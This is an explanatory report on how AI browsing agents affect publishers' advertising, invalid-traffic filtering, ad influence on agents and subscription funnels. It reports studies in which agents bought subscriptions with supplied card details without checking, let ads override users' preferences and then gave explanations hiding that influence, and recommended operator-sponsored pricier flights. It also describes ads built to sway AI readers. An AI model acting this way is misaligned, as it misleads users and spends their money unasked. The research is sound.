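Advertisers who pay per click could lose money in the same way. In *ChatGPT Atlas browser could drain ad budgets by mimicking human clicks*, Adegbola reports that the marketing software company Search Atlas warned that ad networks treat the Atlas browser as an ordinary user, so advertisers pay for its clicks. Search Atlas's claim that current detection methods can't flag such agents is too strong, since DoubleVerify lists Atlas and Comet sessions among the traffic that its own product identifies. How often agents click on ads,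 or even notice them, is a separate question.

### The cost of serving the page

Publishers pay for the servers and network capacity that deliver their pages, even when a page earns nothing. Many have little or no idea how much of this bill comes from bots, according to draft guidance that the IAB Tech Lab released in May 2026. AdExchanger's *How Much Are Bots Costing You?* quotes the Tech Lab's Hillary Slattery, who wants every site owner to know which bots visit, how often, and at what cost. Companies that deliver pages for a site, such as Fastly and Akamai, can produce these figures but do so only if the site asks.

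Slattery suggests cutting the bill by sending bots a plain-text version of the page, which has everything a program needs but leaves out the images and layout. This version would normally carry no display advertising, so it suits visitors that wouldn't have loaded the ads anyway.

Bots often arrive together, so the total cost of serving them can matter more than the cost of any one page. Brian Alvey of WordPress VIP, which hosts publishers' sites, compares the surges from AI scrapers to denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with requests until it fails. A site has to pay for enough capacity to handle the surge or for tools that limit it.

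Perplexity spokesman Jesse Dwyer told Digiday that sending the Comet assistant to a site costs the company 350 to 2,300 times what the publisher spends on serving one page view. If the publisher spends a hundredth of a cent, Perplexity would spend between 3.5 and 23 cents. Even 3.5 cents is more than the 1.2 cents in advertising that the hypothetical site earns when a person views a page. But Perplexity chose to spend that money on a service for its own users, which doesn't compensate a publisher whose page earned nothing.

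### How the industry removes non-human impressions

The main rules come from the Media Rating Council, an American body that accredits companies that measure audiences. Its *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) divides invalid traffic into two categories.

General invalid traffic is invalid traffic that a company can identify by routine means, such as checking a visitor against a list. It includes known crawlers, traffic from data centres that consistently produce invalid visits, and browsers that can't display images. Much of it is harmless. A search engine's crawler, for example, counts as invalid because it isn't a potential customer, even though nobody considers it fraudulent.

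Sophisticated invalid traffic is harder to find and can require advanced analysis or human investigation. Examples include bots that pose as people, computers that criminals have hijacked, and ads stacked so that only the top one is visible. Much of it involves deception, but it also includes some ordinary automation, such as testing software.

Every accredited company must look for general invalid traffic and remove what it finds from the counts that determine payment. The Media Rating Council strongly encourages companies to look for sophisticated invalid traffic too, but doesn't require it. Companies that look for it often remove it some time after detecting it, partly because the analysis is slow and partly because an instant response would help fraudsters work out how the filter works.

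A filter can act before or after an ad is sold. Before the sale, it checks the visitor while bidders are still deciding, and a suspected bot gets no bids. *Seeing Beyond the Headlines* (Azad and Waters, 2026) reports that HUMAN Security filters tens of millions of AI-related bid requests a week. After the sale, a filter deletes impressions from the logs.

Google relies mostly on the second approach. It has historically blocked less than 2% of ad requests in advance, according to its *Description of Methodology*, which covers the system advertisers use to buy clicks and video ads. Google doesn't charge for the clicks it filters out, about 80% of which are general invalid traffic. It finalizes its click reports at the end of each month but can still credit advertisers if it finds a problem later. In November 2026, it began showing advertisers how much the filters had saved them (Adegbola, 2026,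 *Google Ads launches Invalid Traffic Overview Card*). The new display lists estimated savings separately from credits issued after billing (Osmundson, 2026, *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card*).

Filters matter a good deal for clicks. DoubleVerify's *Swat that bot* reports that AI bots generated up to 15% of all clicks in "unprotected media", meaning campaigns without the kind of filter DoubleVerify sells. The 15% is the top of a range, although PPC Land's *DoubleVerify ad fraud drops 41% in North America, 45% in EMEA* gives it as the overall share.

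These rules protect advertisers better than they protect publishers. When a filter removes an impression, the advertiser doesn't pay for it and the publisher earns nothing for serving the page. Google may also suspend or close the account of a publisher that keeps receiving a lot of invalid traffic, even if the publisher did nothing to attract it. MonetizeMore, which sells protection against invalid traffic, warns that a publisher can lose all its unpaid Google revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*).

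### Adalytics' evidence that bots receive ads anyway

In March 2025, Adalytics, a company that analyses advertising data for large brands, examined how well the filters worked. Its report, *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, uses the records of three bots that crawl the web for purposes such as research and security, not to earn money from ads. The records go back more than seven years, cover over two million websites, and show which ads loaded on the pages the bots opened.

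Thousands of brands, including Procter & Gamble, Pfizer and the US Navy, had paid companies to place ads that ended up being shown to these bots. This had been happening since at least 2020. Some of the Navy's ads went to bots that identified themselves as bots and ran in Google's data centres, although the ads' code referred to DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. Some bots received ads aimed at particular kinds of customer, even though they had no browsing history or cookies from which to infer their interests.

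Adalytics also checked how Integral Ad Science (IAS), DoubleVerify's main competitor, labeled bot visits on publishers' sites. IAS's software marked as human 17% of visits from self-declared bots and 77% of visits from bots that didn't declare themselves. In some cases it correctly identified a bot, but the page still served it ads.

DoubleVerify replied that Adalytics had misrepresented how DoubleVerify, IAS and HUMAN Security handle general invalid traffic. The objection has some force, because the rules allow an ad to load for a bot as long as someone removes the impression before billing. The crawl records alone therefore don't show that any advertiser lost money. Adalytics' evidence of billing comes from log files and invoices belonging to some of its clients, and it doesn't establish how common such charges are. The objection is weaker for visits mislabelled as human, because a later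 filter can remove those impressions only if it catches the mistake.

None of the three bots was an agent working for a user, and the research came before Atlas and Comet. The research is still relevant to remote automated browsers, which also load full pages from data centres. Some of Adalytics' clients had found AI companies' crawlers in their own logs. Adalytics identified publishers that consistently served no ads to one of the self-declared bots, so publishers can withhold ads from a visitor that identifies itself.

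### Why a shopper's agent fits neither category

In MediaPost's *In Industry First, DoubleVerify Will Validate Non-Human Agent Traffic*, Gilit Saporta, who leads DoubleVerify's fraud laboratory, describes shopping for her children. She has no time to search every shop's site for hair products, so she asks the agent Comet to shop for something with a peach scent. Comet may load several ads along the way. Saporta probably sees none of them, but she has money to spend and wants exactly what some of the advertisers sell.

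Saporta's agent resembles general invalid traffic because it is a program. But crawlers are excluded because they buy nothing, and her agent may be minutes away from a purchase. It also resembles sophisticated invalid traffic because it automates an ordinary person's browser. The Media Rating Council's examples of that are infected or hijacked devices and automated activity that somebody rewards, whereas Saporta installed the browser and gave it the task herself, and nobody is trying to inflate an advertising bill.

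An agentic browser also mixes human and agent traffic. Saporta might read an article herself, hand the next search to the agent, then take over again to choose between two bottles. Under the 2020 rules, when a single device produces both valid and invalid traffic, companies should preserve the valid part where they can. But the rules were written with compromised computers in mind, and valid traffic is harder to separate when control passes back and forth within one visit.

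The argument for counting the impression is that a buyer's representative received it. The argument against is that advertisers pay to influence people, and Saporta can't remember or be persuaded by an ad she never saw. The second argument is stronger for brand advertising, which works by making a name familiar. For an ad that states a price or a discount, whether the impression should count depends on whether the agent uses the information.

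In practice, measurement companies still treat agents as invalid traffic:

- IAS counts declared AI agents as general invalid traffic, so that advertisers don't pay for them. It told Digiday, for Digiday's *When bots look like buyers*, that it doesn't regard them as fraud.
- HUMAN Security puts every agent that declares itself in the general category and undeclared or deceptive automation in the sophisticated one, according to Azad and Waters.
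- DoubleVerify reports three groups separately: declared AI bots, scrapers that hide their identity, and agentic browsing. It describes all three as covering types of invalid traffic.

HUMAN Security categorizes an agent by whether it identifies itself, not by whether its user wants to buy something. Saporta's agent could therefore be put in the same category as a criminal's bot.

When DoubleVerify announced the product in November 2025, MediaPost reported that the company aimed to exclude bad agents and include those acting for real consumers, so an ad that no human saw might still count as valid. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, argues in AdExchanger's *Advertising's Next Audience Isn't Human* that the term "invalid traffic" no longer covers all non-human activity, and calls for new or separate definitions. DoubleVerify would profit from selling the checks that such definitions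 require, but the problem Zagorski describes is real.

The Media Rating Council hasn't decided when "human-involved" exposure to ads through an agent should count. Its *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), published in July, uses the term "agentic validity" for this question and lists it among the unresolved "grey-areas". The same list includes "publisher collateral damage", where scraping by AI companies makes a site's traffic look worse than it is. The council plans to publish a draft of its first AI standards in early 2027 and a second phase by the middle of that year, according to *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards* (Rijo, 2026).

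The IAB Tech Lab has concentrated on helping sites manage bots. Its draft guidance of May 2026 sets out the options and their costs but doesn't tell sites which bots to admit, according to PPC Land's *IAB Tech Lab opens bot management guidance for public comment* (2026). Asked whether the guidance tells sites which to admit, Slattery answered "Hell no". IAB Australia, by contrast, recommends that publishers admit live AI agents under conditions and restrict them on pages that depend on advertising, according to PPC Land's *IAB Australia forces every crawler into one of four verdicts*.

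The IAB, the trade association linked to the Tech Lab, spent much of 2026 working on a related question. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported in August that the IAB was trying to define what counts as an advertising exposure when an agent encounters the ad. The IAB framework's author told Digiday that one side might see advertising to an agent as an interesting test, while the other would call it deception. The IAB has since published the framework, which addresses who chose a product and who can prove it, according to *AI-shaped sales often get credited to search and direct, IAB warns* (Rijo, 2026).

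### The buyer that left Salon

In late 2025 a mid-sized buyer of advertising stopped all its spending on Salon, an American news and opinion site, after IAS sent it a report warning of invalid traffic there. Justin Wohl, Salon's former chief revenue officer, who still worked for the site on contract, told Digiday that the cause was a spike in visits from agents. At the time, neither IAS nor DoubleVerify separated agents from other general invalid traffic, so the buyer couldn't tell from the category alone whether the traffic came from AI assistants or some other kind of bot.

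Wohl called the decision "super reactive", since plenty of Salon's readers were still human. The buyer could have avoided showing ads to the suspect visitors, or avoided paying for those ads. The decision seems even stranger because, under IAS's own policy, advertisers shouldn't pay for impressions that IAS recognises as general invalid traffic. The buyer may have worried about bots that IAS had missed. If a filter finds many bots on a site, a buyer can reasonably suspect that others got through, and has little reason to investigate one site when there are thousands to choose from.

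Paul Bannister, chief revenue officer of Raptive, which manages advertising for many publishers, was much less worried. "I think it's more fear right now than reality," he said. Raptive had investigated and hadn't found enough of this traffic to be "worth worrying about", though Bannister accepted that other kinds of site might differ.

The available numbers mostly support Bannister. TollBit counted one AI visit for every 31 human visits around that time, and many of the AI visits were simple fetches that load no ads. In February 2026 Azad and Waters wrote for HUMAN Security that agents weren't a main driver of advertising abuse compared with established kinds of fraud. The company sells protection against bots and would gain from alarm about agents, which makes its reassurance more credible.

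A site can still have a bad month even if the average is low. Salon's case rests on Wohl's account, and Digiday doesn't report how many agent visits there were or how much money the buyer withdrew. The case is good evidence that an alarm can drive a buyer away, but we can infer little from it about how often this happens.

### What agents could cost the hypothetical site

The hypothetical site has 1,000,000 human visits a month and earns $24,000 from advertising. If 300,000 of those visits pass to agents that load no advertisements, its advertising income becomes

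700,000 visits × 2 pages × 3 impressions × $4 ÷ 1,000 = $16,800

The site loses $7,200, or 2.4 cents for each visit that an agent makes instead of a person. It would lose the same amount if the agents loaded every ad and the filters removed every impression.

A much smaller number of agents could cost the site more per visit if they led an advertiser to leave. Suppose agents replace people on only 30,000 visits and load all the ads. They generate 180,000 impressions, worth $720 at the usual price. The filters remove these impressions, and advertising income falls to $23,280. A buyer that provides a fifth of the remaining income then sees that 3% of the site's impressions were invalid and leaves. If nobody else wants the space, the site loses another $4,656 that had been paying for ads shown to people, more than six times the value of the agents' impressions.

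Other bidders would normally take some of the space. The buyer had been paying a $4 CPM for 1,164,000 human impressions, so if the next-highest bidders offer $3, its departure costs the site only $1,164. This is still more than the $720 that the agents' impressions cost the site. Even if prices across the wider market didn't change, the replacement bids would have to average about $3.38 before the buyer's departure cost less than that. The site would be worse off if several buyers relied on the same measurement company, because they might all receive the same alarm.

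Blocking every bot wouldn't solve the problem. Advertising companies use their own crawlers to read ads.txt, a file that lists the companies authorised to sell a site's ad space. Slattery told AdExchanger that sites that block every bot also shut out these crawlers, and eventually lose automated bids because buyers can't confirm that the seller is genuine.

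## Do agents notice and act on advertisements?

Agents act on some advertisements. An ad's effect depends mainly on its code and its relevance to the agent's task, so an eye-catching picture may have no effect. The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that researchers at the University of Applied Sciences Upper Austria published in 2025.

### Booking a romantic holiday

For *Are AI Agents Interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) built a mock hotel-booking site with a banner ad, a sponsored listing and a grid of ordinary hotels. They gave four agents ten tasks, such as "Book me the cheapest romantic holiday", and ran each task ten times per agent. Three of the agents combined a language model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model control a web browser. The fourth was OpenAI's Operator.

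The banner advertised a Valentine's offer at Boutique Hotel L'Amour in Paris, for €202 a night instead of €289. Its words were ordinary text in one version of the site and part of a picture, with a clickable button on top, in another. The table shows clicks in 100 runs.

| Agent | Text banner: banner clicks | Text banner: sponsored listing clicks | Picture banner: banner clicks | Picture banner: sponsored listing clicks |
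|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 | 0 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 12 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29 | 3 | 47 | 4 |
| Operator | 47 | 20 | not reported | not reported |

When shown the text banner, the three Browser Use agents made 136 of their 197 completed bookings (69%) through it. But the ad suited the tasks almost perfectly, since most asked for something romantic and one asked for Paris. The advertised hotel also appeared in the ordinary grid, and no version of the site was free of ads, so we can't tell how many of these bookings the banner caused.

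Price mattered more than the banner. When the task asked for something cheap, 90–100% of runs ended with the Landhotel Rosengarten at €139 a night. Stöckl and Nitu conclude that agents prefer structured facts, such as price, to visual or emotional appeal. The evidence is strong on price but more mixed on visual appeal, because turning the text into a picture cut banner clicks for Claude and GPT-4o and increased them for Gemini.

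An ad could also influence an agent that never clicked on it, and that influence would not show up in click counts. With the picture banner, Claude chose Boutique Hotel L'Amour from the ordinary grid 24 times, and each time it cited the banner's content when explaining its choice.

### Looking for a subscription on a news site

For the second experiment in *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) made a working copy of tt.com, the site of the Austrian newspaper Tiroler Tageszeitung. The ten tasks included taking out a subscription, finding coupon codes, summarising sports news and entering a sweepstake. Each of the same three models ran every task ten times through Browser Use, for a total of 300 baseline runs, and the researchers tested Operator separately. They added invented card details to the relevant prompts so that agents wouldn't refuse to pay just because they lacked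 that information.

Four of the tasks could lead to a subscription. In those, the agents clicked in only two places.

| Agent | "Order Now" strip at the bottom | "Subscribe" link in the header | Side banners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 23 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Operator | 0 | 30 | 0 |

The Browser Use agents made 79 of their 119 clicks on the strip at the bottom, which was itself an ad for the newspaper's subscriptions. The zeros in the last column therefore don't mean that agents ignore advertising.

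The side banners were linked images. Nitu and colleagues removed the bottom strip and then tried several ways of making the banners noticeable. The next table shows in how many of ten runs each agent clicked a side banner.

| Side banner | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture inside a link | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Button painted into the picture | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description in accessibility attributes | 0 | 4 | 10 |
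| Real button on top of the picture | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Off-screen text describing the banner | 9 | 10 | 10 |

### Why a button matters more than a picture

Browser Use reads the page's code and gives the model a description of its text, links and buttons. The model picks an action, such as clicking a button, and the program carries it out and reads the page again. An unlabelled picture adds almost nothing to this description. Blind people who use screen readers have the same problem with unlabelled ads, and the off-screen text that worked so well on agents is a standard way to help them.

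Operator works from screenshots, so it could in principle read a button drawn into an image. It never clicked one, probably because the "Subscribe" link at the top of the page already served the same purpose.

In the hotel experiment, Stöckl and Nitu put the Valentine's Day keyword into the picture on the sponsored listing. Claude then booked that hotel in 8 of 20 runs of the two Valentine's tasks, having never booked it in those tasks before. A model working through Browser Use can evidently pick up words from a picture, even if it doesn't recognise the picture as something to click.

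Both kinds of agent also tended to stop at the first adequate option, which economists call satisficing. When the two side banners had identical buttons, the Browser Use agents only clicked the left one. At first, none of them found a combined print and digital offer one screen further down. When the researchers told them to look for discount codes, Claude found it in eight runs out of ten, Gemini in one and GPT-4o in none. When the researchers moved a coupon ten screens down, the agents missed it in all 30 runs and never scrolled more than five times.

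Agents noticed the content of moving ads mostly by luck. In every run, Claude saw a coupon code on the third slide of a rotating ad because Claude was slow enough to still be on the page when the slide appeared. But Operator found the same code deliberately, by clicking through the slides.

The hotel site's banner did well because it had a working button and answered the request directly. The news site's side banners did badly because they had no button and an easier route to the same subscription was always available.

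### The sweepstake that cost money

In one task, the agents had to look for sweepstakes and sign up for any they found. The site offered 20% off digital subscriptions and a chance to win a trip for two to Jesolo, Italy, but only subscribers could enter. GPT-4o and Claude each bought a subscription in all ten runs. Gemini bought one in seven runs and didn't recognise the offer as a sweepstake in the other three. Operator declines such tasks.

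The agents paid when a purchase was a necessary step in the task, but none bought a subscription that would only have helped them read a paywalled article. Nitu and colleagues call these purchases a failure of cost-benefit analysis, which is a little harsh given that the user had supplied a card number and asked to be entered in a prize draw. But someone who asks for that may well not expect to be charged, and the agents could have checked first.

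Pressure alone didn't work. Claude and Gemini accepted ordinary cookie notices in every run, but all three models refused one that claimed "97.3% of users choose full activation". An advertiser would therefore do better to make a purchase a necessary step towards the agent's goal than to pressure the agent.

Newer models have replaced all of those in the two experiments, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to agents in late 2026, which may well scroll further and ask more questions before paying. Some later work points the same way as the experiments. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) tested web agents on 14 tasks in shopping, travel, dining and housing, and found that discounts and advertisements frequently overrode the preferences and values that users had given the agents. The agents then produced explanations that hid this influence.

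### Do shopping agents avoid sponsored products?

A "Sponsored" label makes an agent slightly less likely to choose a product, but the better position that comes with sponsorship can outweigh this. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected the agents' choices.

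They then estimated an effect, β, for each change to a listing. If an agent would otherwise choose a product with probability p, the new probability is

p × e^β ÷ (1 − p + p × e^β)

For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" label had an effect of −0.248, which multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by e^−0.248, or 0.780. If GPT-4.1 would choose a product 10% of the time without the label, adding the label lowers that to 0.1 × 0.780 ÷ (0.9 + 0.078), or 8.0%. The first two rows below are the researchers' own figures, and the last two are calculated from their estimates.

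| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add the shop's "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to the top row and add "Sponsored" | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

A seller who pays for the top row still gains a lot with Claude and GPT-4.1, but very little with Gemini. The last two rows of the table slightly understate the gain because they leave out the product that moves down to make room.

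These effects persisted when the agents received a plain ranked list of data instead of a web page, so they don't come from the page's appearance. But they are unstable, and one update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A sponsor could therefore pay for a good position that becomes a bad one after a model update.

### How much a sales pitch is worth

A seller can also influence an agent without buying an ad, by rewriting its product description. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most of the rewrites made no significant difference to market share, but a few raised it by more than 20 points.

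Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the strength of a sales pitch in money. They showed a model two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to one of the descriptions, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." They then raised the price of that product until the model chose it at most half the time. The price premium at that point is the value of the sentence.

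At equal prices, six of these additions looked equally strong, each winning at least 95% of choices, but their values ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. On a $100 pair of headphones, the strongest would let the seller charge $21.40 more before the agent became indifferent. Preferring a best-seller can be rational, but the model couldn't check the claim. The reference model was GPT-4o, so newer agents may value the same sentence differently.

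Mark Zagorski of DoubleVerify expects agents to be harder to fool than this. In AdExchanger, he gives the example of a hotel that calls itself family-friendly but whose reviews complain that it lacks amenities for children. An agent could compare the two and discount the claim. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. It tested how agents choose between software tools using descriptions written by the tools' providers. The agents gave checkable claims no more weight than empty praise such as "world-class", and praise sometimes drew them to tools that couldn't do the job.

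Instructions only sometimes protect against this kind of influence. A warning about sales language changed the behaviour of one model out of five in that study, and telling Allouah and colleagues' agents to ignore position made little difference. A more specific request worked much better in *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), where the bias came from the assistant's operator, whose instructions hinted at a sponsor. Ten open-source models recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price, in 46.9% of cases. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%.

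Paid listings already reach some agents outside the laboratory. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) surveyed servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents call outside tools such as a product search. Of the 101,363 open servers, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. Of the 6,499 ads the researchers collected, 9.3% were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and about two thirds of the links hid their destination.

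Since the label reduces a seller's sales, leaving it off is profitable. That may not be the motive here, because most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify were affiliate links that the server's operator had added. Whatever the motive, an agent can't discount an ad if nothing identifies it as an ad.

### Selling space on pages that only machines read

Some publishers now sell ads meant for agents. Time magazine started on 28 July 2026, with Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute as its first buyers, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026). Time sends approved AI bots a plain-text version of each article, and some versions include questions and answers about the advertiser under a "sponsored content" label.

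Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, requested the same Time pages under the names of different bots. *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents* (Lane, 2026) reports ads on about a quarter of the plain-text pages. On those pages, the ad came before the article and made up between 41% and 70% of the text. Ally's ad included the question "What online banks have no ATM fees?", which many people might ask a chatbot but few would ask a news magazine. *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In* (Schmalbach, 2026) also reports that Time serves separate versions of its site to people and bots.

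The buyer gets a chance to influence an AI answer, but no guarantee that the answer will mention the brand. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that Time sells one ad per page, at a premium it won't disclose, and counts the AI bots that visit. Its technology partner, Mobian, then asks AI search engines the ad's questions and tracks how often, how favourably and how accurately they describe the brand. These buyers know that no person will see the ad, unlike advertisers who are billed for a bot by mistake.

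Oasy, a company in Amsterdam, sells similar ads to other publishers' advertisers at a CPM based on bot traffic. The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) interviewed its co-founder, Choy Travers, who compares them to a billboard on a motorway, because the advertiser can't prove who bought something as a result. (The Media Copilot runs Oasy's ads on its own site.)

Lane found that Time sends the same ads to training crawlers, search indexers and bots fetching a page for a waiting user. The number of bots reached is therefore a vague measure of what an advertiser has bought. A waiting user might act within a minute of the bot's visit, while an ad that reaches a training crawler might have some effect on a future model, or none.

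Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, argues that showing an ad to an agent may be worth more than showing it to a person because the agent keeps what it reads. His evidence is that AI services visit some Time articles more often than AI answers appear to cite them. "So clearly they're storing the information," he told The Media Copilot. TollBit's tests showed that AI services do reuse stored pages, but outsiders can't see every answer, so the gap could also come from citations they missed. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, goes further, saying that influencing ChatGPT means "potentially" influencing all of ChatGPT. Fetching a page for one question normally affects only that answer, so the ad would have to enter the model's training or an index that serves many users to have that effect.

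### Is this advertising or deception?

Perplexity, which licenses Time's content, blocked the ads from influencing its search results and called them deceptive. It also warned that publishers using such ads risk a lower trust score in its index, according to Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’*. Howard replied that the format was the most transparent way to present the information to a crawler. Time and Perplexity met and compared the two versions of a page side by side, but neither changed its position.

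An honest ad aimed at an agent would identify itself as an ad, make true claims and leave the agent free to reject them. Time's ads come much closer to that standard than the deceptive pop-ups in an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Stöckl and Nitu cite. Agents clicked the pop-ups 86% of the time and often failed at their task. Time's label names the advertiser, so an agent that reads the whole page has enough information to discount the ad.

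Many AI systems split a page into chunks and retrieve only those that match a question. Time's label is at the top of a long block, so a chunk from the middle can contain the bank's claims under Time's name with no sign that anyone paid for them. Oasy tries to avoid this by keeping each ad and its label in a single short chunk. An AI system could still drop the label when it writes the answer, and Fast Company Middle East points out that no settled standard requires it to keep the label.

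Existing law assumes that people see an ad next to its label. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching the label to each item as data, so that the user's software can display it regardless of what the model writes. In *United bans AI agents from bookings as Brussels targets paid AI picks*, Rijo (2026) reports that European regulators are also moving towards disclosure of paid AI recommendations.

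A second objection is that Time shows agents something its readers can't see. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* quotes Schmalbach's complaint that human readers "have no idea it exists". Search engines call this practice cloaking when a site uses it to mislead them, and Google has long penalised it. Lane found that Time sends Google's crawler the same page it sends people, which avoids the problem with Google, the company most likely to penalise it.

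Sending bots a plain-text copy is harmless in itself, and the IAB Tech Lab's Slattery recommends it as a way to save money. But the extra paid material makes the two versions different in substance. If Time displayed the same block to human readers, they could at least check what their agents had read. Time could do this cheaply, though 20 kilobytes of questions about project management might clutter an article on wildfires.

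### What an agent's attention is worth

An ad that only makes a name familiar doesn't work on an agent, because the agent usually retains nothing from the page after the task ends. But when the agent chooses the product, even a small change in its choice changes what the user buys.

An agent can also influence the choice when a person makes the final decision. In the two experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. They were much more likely to choose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted it than when a conventional search page put it near the top. The experiments had 2,012 participants, according to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). However, the chatbot had instructions to sell, and an agent that had only read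 an ad would probably promote the product less strongly.

The value of an ad shown to an agent can be written as

chance that the agent is choosing such a product × change in the chance that it picks this one × profit from the sale

Suppose an agent is shopping in an online store, and paying for the top row raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to 19.8%, as in the GPT-4.1 example. If each sale brings a profit of $10, the position is worth 0.098 × $10, or 98 cents, each time an agent makes this choice. Suppose instead that a bank places an ad on a news article, where one agent in 10,000 is helping someone choose a bank. Even if the ad works just as well and a new customer is worth $200, each impression is worth only 0.0001 × 0.098 × $200, or about 0.2 cents. That is $1.96 per thousand impressions (CPM), roughly half of what the hypothetical site earns from human readers.

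These numbers are invented, except for the effect in the top row, but the contrast between the two pages should hold widely. Agents' attention is valuable mainly on pages where they are choosing something to buy, and most articles aren't pages of that kind, so a publisher of product reviews has more to sell than a newspaper does. Both also depend on the AI company letting the ad through. If the company filters it out, as Perplexity does with Time's ads, the ad can't change the agent's choice and is worth nothing to the advertiser.

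## What happens to subscriptions and sign-ups when software does the reading?

Agents can reduce sign-ups at a site that sells subscriptions, even though the site doesn't need its readers to look at advertisements. People usually visit a site several times before they subscribe, and an agent that reads and summarises an article can replace one of those visits. Because existing subscribers keep paying, a site can lose many potential new ones well before its income falls noticeably.

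### Why return visits matter

Suppose Anna is following a dispute about a new stadium in her city. Her local newspaper lets her read five articles a month for free. When she opens a sixth, the site asks her to register. She gives her email address, starts receiving the morning newsletter and subscribes to the paper in the spring.

If Anna instead asks an agent about the stadium every week, it may fetch the same six articles, but she never sees the request for her email address and may not notice which newspaper did the reporting. If the agent draws on five local sites, she might not reach the limit on any of them. Some agentic browsers can reportedly read text behind certain paywalls.

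Martin and colleagues treat the paywall as the point where a reader must subscribe or stop reading. Anna's agent spares her that decision. In the Austrian newspaper experiment, the agents that bought subscriptions did so because their task required it, not because they had grown used to reading the newspaper.

Readers who find a site through several channels subscribe far more often. Media Operator's *Publisher insights from Piano’s subscription benchmark report* gives a conversion rate of 2.37% for people who arrive through four or five channels, such as search, social media and email, and 0.04% for people who arrive through one. Keen readers use more channels and subscribe more, so adding a channel wouldn't raise a reader's chance of subscribing by nearly that much.

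Registered users can also take a long time to subscribe. In Piano's 2022 data, over 40% of the registered users who eventually paid did so after the first month, according to MediaPost's *Subscription Conversions Depend on Device, Other Factors*. A site can therefore get Anna's email address and still lose the sale if she starts using an agent a few weeks later.

### The funnel as a multiplication

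The number of new subscribers in a month is roughly

people who visit × share who reach the article limit × share of those who register × share of those who pay

Suppose the hypothetical site's 1,000,000 monthly visits come from 500,000 people. The following rates are invented, but they produce the 200 new subscribers assumed earlier. The 4% in the last stage is cautious, since 9.88% of registered users converted in older Piano data reported by Scire.

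| Situation | People | Reach the limit | Register | Pay | New subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 500,000 | 10% | 10% | 4% | 200 |
| 30% of people stop visiting | 350,000 | 10% | 10% | 4% | 140 |
| The others also delegate some of their reading | 350,000 | 7% | 10% | 4% | 98 |

A 30% fall at any one stage reduces new subscribers by 30%. If two stages each fall by 30%, as in the last row, the site keeps 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of its new subscribers.

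The second row assumes that people who stop visiting were as likely to subscribe as everyone else, but the best available data suggests they were less likely.

### What publishers' data shows about search

Silberman, in *What happened to search traffic in 2025?*, analysed hundreds of sites that use Piano's software. Search traffic fell by 36% during 2025, but revenue fell by only 16%, because new subscription revenue per search visitor rose by 31%:

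0.64 × 1.31 = 0.84

If the remaining visitors were worth as much as before, the missing 36% had produced only about 16% of the revenue, so each was worth about 45% as much as the average search visitor. If the same were true of the 30% who left the hypothetical site, it would gain 173 new subscribers a month instead of 140.

Price increases may make this picture look slightly better than it is. Digiday's *Subscriptions are rising at big news publishers* reports that 14 publishers raised subscription prices by 5% in 2025. If Piano's clients did the same, the number of new subscribers from search fell by about 20% (0.84 ÷ 1.05 = 0.80).

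The largest losses were among people who came from search and opened a single page in a month. They fell from 18% of the total audience in January to 12% in December, while the most engaged search visitors fell from 3.3% to 3%. The single-page visitors brought in 0.3% of new subscription revenue, and Silberman concludes that the decline reduced the pool of potential subscribers far more than it reduced revenue.

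That 0.3% probably understates their importance, because Piano sorts people by what they do in one month. Someone might find a site through Google in March, then read it every day in May and subscribe. Piano would count that person as a single-page visitor in March and the subscription as coming from a highly engaged visitor in May. If fewer people discover a site this year, some of the resulting drop in subscriptions won't show up until later.

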